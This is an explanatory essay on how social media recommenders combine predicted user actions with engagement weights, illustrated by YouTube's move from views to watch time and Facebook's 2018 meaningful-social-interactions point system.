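# Engagement weights in recommender systems and the value decisions they carry

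## How a feed's ranking score is built from predictions and weights

A recommender system, or ranker, is software that selects items for a user and orders them by a score. Facebook's feed, YouTube's home page and the timeline on X (formerly Twitter) each use one because there are far more posts and videos than anyone could look at. Facebook (2021) said it had, on average, more than 1,000 posts a day to choose from for each user. An item's position in the list therefore strongly affects whether the user sees it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it.

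The score is built mainly from engagement, meaning any recorded user action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent looking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose contributors include researchers at Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behavior that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or somebody else. This definition leaves open whether the correlation holds and for which kind of value. To add these actions up in a ranker, somebody at the company has to decide how many likes a comment is worth. The resulting number is an engagement weight.

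### From thousands of posts to one ordered list

Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described Facebook's procedure to the public as four elements: an inventory of available stories, signals about them, predictions of what the user will do, and a relevancy score for each story. Other companies seem to work similarly. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reviewed company posts, engineers' papers and leaked documents and found the same basic structure at all the major news and social media services for which they had public information.

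When a user opens Facebook, the software collects every post that friends, groups and pages have shared with that user since the last login, plus older posts the user hasn't seen. A lightweight model then narrows these to about 500. Instagram's Explore page draws on the whole service and starts from billions of items, so Meta applies several rough filters in sequence and passes only the best 100 candidates to its most precise model (Meta, 2023).

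For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions on it. Its inputs include the type of post, the relationship between viewer and author, and the viewer's past habits. Engineers train the model on records of past engagement to predict accurately, so correctly predicting a furious comment counts as much as correctly predicting a congratulatory one. An action or quantity that a model learns to predict is called a prediction target.

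The software then multiplies each probability by the weight for that action, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. A final step adds variety, for instance by avoiding several videos in a row.

The weights also affect an earlier stage of ranking. Meta trains an early filter for Explore to predict which posts the final ranker would put at the top of its list. When engineers change a weight and retrain the filter, the change also affects which posts reach the final ranker.

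### The weighted sum

In symbols, the score is

score(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ · P(action k | u,i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and k indexes the actions that the system predicts (k = 1 might be a like, k = 2 a comment). P(action k | u,i) is the estimated probability that user u takes action k if item i appears in the feed. The engagement weight for that action is wₖ, and Σₖ adds up the products of weight and probability for all the actions. Thorburn and colleagues call this kind of formula a value model, as do some of the companies.

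Meta's illustrative formula for Explore adds the terms for clicks and likes and subtracts the term for "see less", the control that lets a user ask for fewer posts of a kind. A negative weight is thus the usual way to make predicted dislike lower a post's score. A formula can have many terms; the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the ranking code that X has published. Facebook's version also lets the weights differ between users, on the grounds that some people express themselves by liking and others by commenting. This doesn't affect the arithmetic below, because a ranker only compares posts within one user's feed.

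Facebook says it uses a weighted sum because it is simple and tractable, but a score can also be a product. Instagram (2020) described a value model that multiplies the probability of a like, raised to the power of one weight, by the probability that the user does not mark the post "not interested", raised to the power of another. Taking the logarithm of this product gives a weighted sum of log-probabilities. In a sum of the probabilities themselves, a good chance of comments can make up for almost no chance of a like, whereas in a product, one factor near zero makes the whole score small.

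### Three posts and one changed weight

In an invented example, a feed has three posts to rank for a user: a cousin's family photo, a news report, and an attack on a politician from a partisan page. Likes have a weight of 1, and reshares (passing another person's post on to one's own contacts) have a weight of 5. The table gives the predicted probabilities and the scores under two different comment weights.

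| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with comment weight 1 | Score with comment weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| News report | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Political attack | 3% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The photo's first score, for example, is 1 × 0.10 for the like, plus 1 × 0.01 for the comment, plus 5 × 0.002 for the reshare, or 0.12. With the comment weight at 1, the photo ranks first and the attack ranks last. Raising the comment weight to 10 reverses the whole order, even though the probabilities stay the same.

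The order reverses in steps as the comment weight rises. Above 1.5 the attack overtakes the news report, above 2 it overtakes the photo, and above 3 the news report also overtakes the photo. Any higher weight leaves these three posts in the same order. For this user, raising the weight from 10 to 30 would therefore change nothing, although raising it from 1 to 3.5 would reverse the whole order. The effect of changing a weight depends on the predicted probabilities for the posts being ranked.

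The ranking also depends on who comments on what. The example assumes that the photo draws likes and the attack draws comments. If family members comment on every picture, the photo might have the highest comment probability of the three, and a higher comment weight would keep it on top.

### Ratios, and how often an action happens

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order. If all three weights in the example double, the scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09 become 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18, and the posts keep their places. One can therefore fix the like at 1 and read every other weight as an exchange rate: with the comment at 10, one percentage point of comment probability is worth ten percentage points of like probability. A single weight tells an outsider very little on its own, since a comment weight of 10 is high beside a like weight of 1 and low beside a like weight of 50. (If the formula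 also subtracts a fixed penalty from some posts, the penalty belongs among the weights for this purpose. Doubling everything else would halve its force.)

An action's influence on the score depends on both its weight and its base rate, which is how often the action occurs per item shown. Base rates are typically lower than the percentages in the table. Narayanan puts the likelihood that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% even on TikTok. If the predictions match the real frequencies, an action adds its weight times its base rate to the average post's score. Suppose that users like one post in 100 and reshare one in 10,000, and that a like has a weight of 1 and a reshare a weight of 20. Likes then add 0.01 to the average score, and reshares add 0.002, a fifth as much despite their larger weight.

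The reshare weight still matters, however. Differences between posts' scores determine the order of a feed, so a term that adds the same amount to every post has no effect on rank, while one that varies between posts can. If one post has a reshare probability of 0.5%, fifty times the base rate, its reshare term is 0.1. That is ten times what the average post gets from likes, and it puts the post at the top unless another is equally unusual. A large weight on a rare action can therefore decide the rank of posts that are unusually likely to draw that action, even if it looks negligible in statistics for the whole feed.

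Facebook presents the linear formula as having the advantage that actions a person rarely takes automatically get a minimal role in ranking. This is true when the weights are of similar size, but a large enough weight cancels the effect. Where Instagram's formula multiplies predictions, a post with twice the usual chance of a like gains the same factor whether likes are common or rare, so the base rate of likes doesn't affect the order of posts.

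### EdgeRank and the move from content to actions

Hand-set weights are older than learned predictions. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, and Chris Cox, then its vice president of product, later recalled that ranking in the beginning "was turning knobs," with photos turned up a little and platform stories turned down a little. According to MarTech's 2013 report *EdgeRank Is Dead*, he and a co-worker adjusted the knobs in response to user feedback, much of it angry.

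By about 2010, Facebook ranked items with a formula called EdgeRank, based on affinity (how close the user was to the poster), a weight, and how recent the item was. According to Narayanan, the weight depended on the type of content, with photos above text, for example, and engineers set both the weight and the affinity rule by hand, without machine learning. MarTech describes the weight as depending on the type of action somebody had taken on the content. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since Narayanan counts comments as a type of item.

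Machine learning replaced EdgeRank around the start of 2011. Engineers then no longer needed a general rule on whether to rank photos above text, because a user who responds more to photos gets higher predicted probabilities for photos. In 2013 Lars Backstrom, who managed News Feed ranking, told MarTech that the software computed the probability that the user would like each story and the probability that the user would hide it. He estimated that the model contained as many as 100,000 weights. Most of these were presumably coefficients that a learning algorithm fits to data, not engagement weights, which are the much shorter list of multipliers on predicted actions.

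In the later system that Narayanan reconstructs from leaked documents, people still set that shorter list of weights by hand, but the weights applied to kinds of action instead of kinds of content. This makes the choice harder to see. Anyone can tell from the formula that a weight on photos favors photos, but an engineer can set a weight on comments without knowing what content will draw comments and so be favored.

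### Four places where a value judgment can enter

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), a paper on rankers that would build understanding across social divides, calls the value model the normative part of the process because it concerns what would be worth having, while the predictions concern what will happen. The paper also points out that designers decide earlier what to predict and how to judge the system as a whole. Counting the demotion of unwanted posts, the engagement weight is one of four places where a value judgment can enter.

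Engineers choose what to predict before they set any weights. A model that predicts only whether a user will comment doesn't distinguish quarrels from congratulations. If engineers predicted replies between friends separately from arguments among strangers, they could keep a high weight on the replies, and the family photo in the example might stay on top. The available data push the choice of target toward engagement. Stray and colleagues note that records of behavior are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than non-engagement signals (evidence of value other than user actions, such as survey answers or quality ratings). Some companies try to make up for the shortage by training a model to predict how a user would answer a survey question, but that prediction is itself a proxy, and they have to keep checking it against real answers.

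The engagement weight sets how much each target counts relative to the others. Facebook says it surveys people about which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and uses the answers to help decide how much each prediction counts. Surveys can show that people value a comment from a friend more than a like, but not whether it is worth three likes or thirty. In the worked example, raising the comment weight from 1 to any value above 3 completely reversed the order of the three posts.

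A demotion reduces a post's score because the company judges the post likely to be harmful or of low quality. Thorburn and colleagues describe it as an additional term in the value model, and on Explore, Meta can filter out or lower such items after scoring. The company must decide what counts as harmful and also how large the reduction should be, and the effects of its size are hard to foresee. Narayanan simulated a network in which users pass posts on to each other, and lowered the probability that a user sees one particular post. A 10% cut left the post's reach almost unchanged, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold because the post no longer got beyond its author's immediate contacts. The model is deliberately simple and Narayanan doesn't rely on the exact figures, but they are a good reason to doubt that a mild demotion always has a mild effect.

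Finally, a company uses a success metric to judge whether a change to the ranker is an improvement. Engineers usually test this with an A/B test, an experiment that gives a random group of users the changed system and compares them with the rest. Suppose a team tests raising the comment weight from 1 to 10. The change will very probably pass if the metric is the number of comments, but it might fail if the metric is the share of users who call their feed worth their time. Teams often add guardrails, which limit how far a change may lower some other measure, and staff have to negotiate when the measures conflict. The success metric can also be a weighted sum, with different weights from those in the ranker. Because a team keeps the weights that do well on the metric and drops the others, whoever chooses the metric also influences the weights. Stray and colleagues conclude that the people who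 define metrics have considerable influence over what a recommender ends up doing.

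## YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by how many views they were likely to draw and began ranking them by how long people were likely to watch. It changed its success metric and its prediction target together, and explained the change publicly at the time. The fullest account of the internal argument is *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's book on company goals, *Measure What Matters* (2018). The chapter is by Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who pushed for the change, and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014. *Stretch* presents the change as a success story, years afterwards, so it is better evidence of what YouTube's managers argued than of what they overlooked.

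### Why maximizing views went wrong

Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the year YouTube launched a machine-learning system to maximize the number of views. Views went up a lot, and at first the team was pleased. Then the engineers looked at whole sessions and noticed that some with more views seemed to be the worst for the viewer.

In an interview with Tandon for the magazine *Businessworld*, Goodrow gave the example of a user who searched for a boxing match and clicked on a thumbnail (a video's preview image) that seemed to show the fight. The video was of somebody talking about the fight, and the user gave up within a minute. He clicked on four such videos before he found the footage. YouTube counted five views, but it would have counted only one if the footage had come first.

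In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, other things being equal, the company should aim to increase watch time. Many people at Google disliked the idea, since Google's search engine was supposed to send users to another site as fast as possible. Goodrow answered with a hypothetical example in which a user asks YouTube how to tie a bow tie and there are two videos to choose from. One takes one minute and teaches the knot precisely. The other takes ten minutes and is very funny, but the viewer may or may not be able to tie a bow tie by the end. Colleagues from search wanted to rank the short video first, and Goodrow wanted the long one. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching even two minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

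Whether viewers who watch longer are happier is an empirical question, and YouTube could have asked them. Goodrow instead assumed that they are "by definition", which counts a viewer as less happy if they watch less because they have to leave for a wedding.

Goodrow won the argument for watch time after six months. On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched its suggested videos to watch time, and views fell by about 20% in a single day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Some video makers phoned to report that YouTube was broken. One, who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, complained about having to go back to work. YouTube made the same change to search on October 12, according to the date on its creator blog.

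YouTube gave its reasons in an August 2012 post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Ranking by views had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they watched, and said it brought video makers more engaged audiences and more chances to earn money. YouTube also acknowledged that it wanted to grow. Households watched several hours of television a day, and it wanted to become more important in people's lives. The post added that the software credited a suggested video with both the time people spent watching it and the viewing that followed.

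YouTube made the change even though Goodrow expected it to reduce revenue significantly at first. YouTube showed ads only before videos, so fewer starts meant fewer ads. He also expected longer viewing to bring more advertising later.

Business Insider reports that as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly, so the new ranker achieved its target. The stated reason for choosing that target was to make viewers happier, but these results don't show that they were, because the evidence for happiness was watch time itself.

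### Training a model to predict seconds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube's ranker predicted watch time. The method adapts logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a user clicks on an impression, which is one showing of a thumbnail.

Logistic regression learns odds, the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. If users click on 40 impressions out of 1,000, the odds are 40/960, or about 0.04. Covington and his co-authors changed how much each training example counts. An impression without a click has a weight of 1, and an impression with a click has a weight equal to the number of seconds the user then watched. A click followed by 150 seconds of viewing counts as much in training as 150 clicks with a weight of 1.

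Suppose that there are N impressions, that users click on k of them, and that Tᵢ is the number of seconds watched after click i. The weighted odds are then

odds = Σᵢ Tᵢ / (N − k) = (Σᵢ Tᵢ / N) · 1 / (1 − k/N) = E[T] / (1 − p)

E[T] is the expected watch time per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero seconds, and p is the share of impressions that get a click. When p is small, 1/(1 − p) is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. srome's blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows that the argument also works for individual predictions. For each user and video, the model learns the watch time multiplied by the odds of a click. The model's raw output is the logarithm of this product, so YouTube takes the exponential to get an estimate in seconds.

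The table applies the formula to the bow-tie search, with invented numbers and a misleading video added.

| Video | P(click) | Seconds watched after a click | Expected seconds per impression | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 8% | 20 | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| One-minute guide | 5% | 55 | 2.75 | 2.89 |
| Ten-minute comedy | 4% | 150 | 6.00 | 6.25 |

If users see the comedy 1,000 times, they click 40 times and watch for 6,000 seconds in total. The true average is 6 seconds per impression, and the model learns odds of 6,000/960, or 6.25. A ranker that maximizes clicks puts the misleading video first and the comedy last. One that maximizes watch time reverses the order, whether it uses the true averages or the learned odds.

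Nobody has to set an engagement weight here, since the viewer's behavior determines how much each click counts, but somebody has to choose the unit. If the unit were the fraction of the video watched, the guide would score much higher than the comedy, because its viewers see 92% of it and the comedy's viewers see only 25%. YouTube explicitly rejected that option in an August 2012 post, telling video makers that a high retention rate was a good indication of engagement but not what the company was optimizing.

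The approximation fails when clicks are common. In a test by srome with clicks on half of all impressions, the true average was 6.28 seconds and the model's estimate was 12.61. The error grows with the click rate, so it can change the order in which videos are ranked. Suppose that half of all users click on one video and watch for 60 seconds, while a tenth click on another and watch for 400. The expected watch times are 30 and 40 seconds, but the learned odds are 60 and 44, so the ranker puts the wrong video first. The error favors videos that draw many clicks, which is the bias YouTube was trying to remove.

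The distortion is small on a page of recommendations, where users click on few of the thumbnails. The estimates are about 2% too high at a click rate of 2%, and about 5% too high at a click rate of 5%. Engineers need to take more care if they discard most of the unclicked impressions to shorten training, because this makes clicks look more common than they are. In another test, srome corrected for the discarded examples by reweighting the rest, and the estimate came within about 1% of the true value. On services like TikTok, engineers have adapted the method to predict a rarer event than a view, such as watching past a set length.

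### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran YouTube's technology side, was about to announce a new company goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, ten times the level at the time. Shortly before he went on stage, he asked a few colleagues for a deadline. They thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 "sounded weird", so they settled on the end of 2016. Mehrotra made the goal seem attainable by pointing out that a billion hours a day was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television.

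Goodrow writes that after adopting the goal, his team never did anything without measuring its effect on watch time, and if a change might slow progress, they estimated by how much and sought internal agreement before going ahead. Engineers looked for gains as small as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found about 150 such improvements. At 0.2% each, these would compound to about 35%. Goodrow had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the deadline.

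YouTube still made some decisions that reduced watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent, a loss more than twice the size of one of the gains engineers were seeking. The managers kept the policy because they thought it was better for viewers, and after three months watch time had risen above its earlier level. A team that judged the policy by a three-week A/B test would have rejected it.

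Wojcicki inherited the goal in 2014 and kept it, although she calls it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else" and writes that she feared it could do harm if the company managed it badly. YouTube reached a billion hours in the fall of 2016. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) told the public that the figure represented people's enjoyment of the videos.

### What YouTube considered and what it left out

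Before the switch, YouTube's managers foresaw and discussed the fall in views, the early loss of revenue and the conflict with the aims of Google's search engine. In the bow-tie example, they openly accepted that some people would get less help with what they came for. Some video makers had already begun to lengthen their videos to game the new system, and in its August 2012 post YouTube told them that this wouldn't necessarily work.

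A person can watch for an hour and regret it, but the published accounts describe no attempt, before the launch or in the first years after it, to check watch time against whether viewers thought their time was well spent. Wojcicki and Goodrow say the company began using satisfaction in recommendations in 2015, when most of the time before its deadline had passed.

The accounts also leave out how much viewing is good for a person. Wojcicki explains that total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each spends watching, and that research showed more potential in finding new viewers than in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. She objects to the second option because it offered less growth. An extra hour from a boy who already watched for four hours counted as much toward the billion-hour goal as an hour from a new viewer.

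The argument for watch time did not consider effects on people other than the viewer. Watch time measures value to the person watching, and it counts a minute of a false medical claim the same as a minute of a concert. One reason for the omission may be how YouTube saw itself. The chapter says that the new ranker would particularly suit music, how-to videos, entertainment and late-night comedy, where a mistaken recommendation mostly wastes some of the viewer's time. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, wrote that clicks, watch time, surveys and likes work well for music and entertainment, but that more people had come for news and information over the years. He conceded that somebody might report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube had chosen watch time for uses like music and entertainment, and kept it as more people came for news and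 information.

Corby-Tuech, in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, blames the billion-hour goal for the spread of far-right videos. Most of the essay's evidence is anecdotes and timing, which can't separate the ranker's effect from that of the audience's own interests. Controlled studies of YouTube's influence on political views are better suited to that question. The essay also quotes a Bloomberg report that, around early 2018, a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that, by engagement, it was among the site's most popular, alongside music, sports and gaming. If the report is accurate, YouTube could not have told from its engagement figures that such a category might need different treatment.

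Wojcicki said in March 2017 that a company can't always understand the downstream effects of its technology, according to Tubefilter's *Susan Wojcicki On YouTube's Social Responsibility* (2017). That is a fair defense for not foreseeing a political movement several years away, but a weaker one for not asking viewers whether they were glad to have watched, which YouTube could have found out with a survey in 2012. Someone may have raised these questions in meetings that neither Wojcicki nor Goodrow describes. Their chapter mentions "unanticipated consequences" of the billion-hour push and gives the example that daily views also soared.

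### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later YouTube ranker, which chooses the videos to suggest beside the one a user is watching. Zhao and colleagues note that a user can click on an item and end up not liking it, so the ranker predicts several kinds of behavior for each candidate. They group these predictions into engagement, which covers clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, which covers likes, ratings and dismissals (when a user tells YouTube to remove a recommendation).

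Zhao and colleagues write that the ranker combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication" and that engineers tune the weights by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. They don't publish the weights or the exact formula. If the weights are exponents, as in Instagram's formula, a long expected watch time is no longer enough to put a video at the top when its predicted satisfaction is very low.

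Much of the paper is about how one neural network can learn such different tasks. If all the tasks share the same internal layers, learning one can make the network worse at another. Zhao and colleagues therefore built several small sub-networks, called experts, and let each task learn its own mixture of them. In A/B tests on YouTube, they measured engagement by time spent on recommended videos and satisfaction by survey ratings. Compared with a smaller conventional network, the version with eight experts raised engagement by 0.45% and satisfaction by 3.07%, while a conventional network that used as much computation raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

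So better predictions can improve both metrics at once. The paper doesn't say what the engineers do when changing the weights raises one and lowers the other, or how much watch time they would give up for a gain in survey ratings. The Mozilla Foundation cites the paper in arguing that YouTube still puts engagement before people's well-being. The paper confirms that clicks and watch time remain in the score, but without the weights an outsider can't tell whether engagement still comes first.

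Some of the satisfaction data are also sparse. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) included a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44% of whom didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. If a user never dismisses a video because they haven't found the button, the model may learn that its recommendations are acceptable.

Clicks are also a flawed signal because people click on what is at the top of a list partly because of its position. A ranker trained on its own logs can therefore treat the effects of its earlier rankings as users' preferences. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network to estimate the effect of position, and they left this effect out when the ranker scored new videos. The correction raised engagement by 0.24%. They acknowledge that the data contain other biases, some perhaps unknown.

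### Quality watch time and the turn to surveys

In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube had introduced two new success metrics in the previous two years. One tracked all the time people spent on the service, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention. Their unnamed sources said the company hadn't yet settled how to calculate it. YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics. According to the same sources, both metrics affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to video makers, so a measure of quality that YouTube was still working out was already influencing people's incomes.

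YouTube later gave the closest thing to a published definition of "valued watchtime". The company says it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five. When viewers don't answer, it relies on a model's predictions.

The measure excludes viewing that people regret, but it still counts the rest by time. Suppose that 90% of the time spent on the bow-tie guide gets four or five stars, compared with half of the time spent on the comedy. The guide then has about 2.5 valued seconds per impression and the comedy has 3, so the comedy still ranks first. It would fall behind the guide only if its share of highly rated time dropped below about 41%. A metric based on the stars alone would favor the guide.

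Surveys and likes also come from the people who chose to watch. Critics accuse the channel Red Ice TV of promoting white supremacy. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told Bergen and Shaw that its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organized groups can distort the signal in the other direction, as when large numbers of viewers disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against company policy.

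Goodrow concedes the same limit with his flat-earth example. For such cases, YouTube relied on external evaluators instead of its audience to judge the quality of videos. It trained models on their consensus to find what it calls borderline content, which it then demoted. YouTube reports that the changes it announced in 2019 reduced US watch time of this content by 70% that year, counting only recommended videos from channels people didn't subscribe to. The figure shows that demotion can greatly reduce viewing, but it doesn't measure whether the evaluators' judgments were right.

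By 2021, YouTube had changed its public answer to the bow-tie question. A video maker asked whether it was better for someone to watch two and a half minutes of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. Under the 2011 rule, the three minutes would have been better. Tubefilter (2021) reports that Goodrow replied that satisfaction mattered most after responsibility, so the answer depended on which video the viewer was likely to find more satisfying.

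Search Engine Journal reported that Todd Beaupré of YouTube described the objective in similar terms in 2025, saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Clicks and watch time remain important in the system, alongside surveys and other feedback. Another YouTube employee, identified as Alves in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, said that the company maximizes long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back to YouTube". Satisfied viewers may come back, but so may viewers who would rather watch less, and a ranker that uses return visits as evidence of satisfaction will treat both alike. None of these statements specifies how much a good survey answer counts relative to another minute of viewing.

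## Facebook's 2018 points for interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favor posts that prompt people to interact with each other. It measured these interactions with a points system called meaningful social interactions (MSI), in which one long comment counted as much as 30 likes. Facebook didn't publish the points, which became public in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and journalists obtained copies. The documents record both the numbers and how staff arrived at them, whereas YouTube's engineers have said only that they tune their weights by hand.

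### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that product managers would now aim to help people interact more with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected the time people spent on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" to go down.

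In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that the ranker already counted how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. The ranker would now also prioritize posts that spark conversations, by predicting which posts a user might want to interact with. Mosseri, who ran News Feed, told CNN at the time that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

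Facebook had another, less publicized reason. Hagey and Horwitz report in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares all fell during 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they concluded that the amount of video and other professionally made content was probably part of the cause.

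Both reasons supported less video and more conversation among friends. In a training video, one employee gave both, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But an unpleasant interaction, such as a quarrel between strangers, also adds to the number of comments, which managers wanted to raise, and it is hard to see how it improves anyone's well-being. Whether MSI could serve both aims therefore depended on which interactions earned points.

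### The points and two invented posts

Hagey and Horwitz give these values:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

In the CNN Business article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reports nearly the same scale from an internal note dated December 21, 2017. Only the value for an RSVP to an event differs, at 15 points in Metz's account, and this difference matters little for ordinary posts.

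The note defined a comment as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Otherwise the test measured only length, so "You are a complete idiot" counted as significant and "Congratulations!" did not.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Metz gives 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The example below compares two posts, using invented interaction counts and assuming a multiplier of 1 for friends. In the first post, somebody tells friends about a new job. In the second, somebody attacks a politician, and everyone who responds is a stranger to the author.

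| | Points each | New job | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Reactions | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Points before multiplier | | 260 | 1,260 |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI points | | 260 | 378 |

The multiplier removes 70% of the attack's points, but the attack still ranks higher because it started with almost five times as many points as the friend's post. The friend's post would rank first only if the multiplier were below about 0.2. Even after the multiplier is applied, a significant comment from a stranger is worth 9 points, which is more than a friend's reaction and as much as nine likes from friends.

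### Where the numbers came from

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted the metric ready by the end of the year. The team therefore had a little over a month to decide, in the words of the December note, "what weight should go on a like vs a comment".

The team asked more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. According to Metz, people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the answers to adjust the multipliers for closeness. Many respondents also put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the person resharing and that person's friends.

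To set the points, the team also drew on experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. The team used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions on their earlier ones. For example, if 1,000 extra likes led to 2 more posts and 1,000 extra comments led to 60 (invented figures), a comment would be worth 30 likes for this purpose. Metz says the process also involved trial and error and human judgment. The final values support this, since a statistical model would be unlikely to produce exactly 1, 5, 15 and 30.

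These experiments suited the aim of getting people to write more, but they measured how a comment affects the person who wrote the post. A comment that encourages that person to post again may bore or upset the hundred others who see it in the News Feed. The points also applied equally to arguments under news stories, while the experiments dealt with feedback on people's own posts.

The points for a reshare are harder to explain. Respondents said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text got 30 points, as much as a significant comment. Facebook may have wanted to count the new conversation that a reshare can start among the sharer's friends. That would be reasonable, but it differs from what the survey found people value in feedback on their own posts.

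Two outside researchers criticized the method when Metz showed them how it worked. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society thought the research was limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said that such a change would require "thousands of different ways of testing it". He added that people in Myanmar saw Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network, so an assumption about friends and family didn't fit there.

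A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of internal and external research had led to MSI, and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the scale at different strengths. Such tests can show how users respond to a changed feed, but they show much less about how publishers will respond, because a publisher has little reason to change its posts while most of its audience still has the old ranker.

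The spokeswoman also said that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares. But changing the relative weights of these actions can reorder a feed even if the actions counted stay the same.

### Success metric and ranking formula

The points could serve two purposes. As a success metric, MSI adds up interactions that have already happened, for instance to compare the two groups in an A/B test. In a ranking formula, the points multiply the predicted probabilities that one user will act on one post. The evidence for these two uses differs, although accounts of MSI often treat them as the same thing.

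Facebook's use of the table as a success metric is well established. Hagey and Horwitz call it a point system for measuring success, and Metz reports that the December note labeled the values the final weights "for the metric" in the first half of 2018. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists other leaked notes with titles such as "Planned MSI Metric Changes in 2020". In an undated internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff included MSI among the "core growth metrics" for a test, along with sessions (visits to the service).

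Facebook also used MSI to assess feeds that it did not rank by MSI. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports a 2018 experiment in which some users got a nearly chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on Facebook, and their MSI had fallen by about 20%.

The ranking formula is less certain. Mosseri's announcement makes clear that the ranker used predicted interactions, and Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook organized the feed to encourage as many MSI points as possible. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan reconstructs a formula from Facebook's public descriptions and the Haugen documents, and he presents it as his best understanding. With closeness as a multiplier, it is

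score(u,i) = a(u,i) · Σₖ wₖ · P(action k | u,i)

This is the ordinary weighted sum of predictions, multiplied by a(u,i), the closeness of user u to the person who posted item i. Narayanan takes the weights wₖ from the Journal's table.

Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post report, says that the ranking algorithm valued a reaction five times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the metric. The reports establish that a significant comment was worth 30 points in the metric, but not that the ranker used this value at launch. Using the same number in both would have been natural, but engineers can raise a metric with ranking weights that differ from the metric's own. For example, if showing people more of their friends' posts led them to write more themselves, it could raise MSI without any increase in the comment weight.

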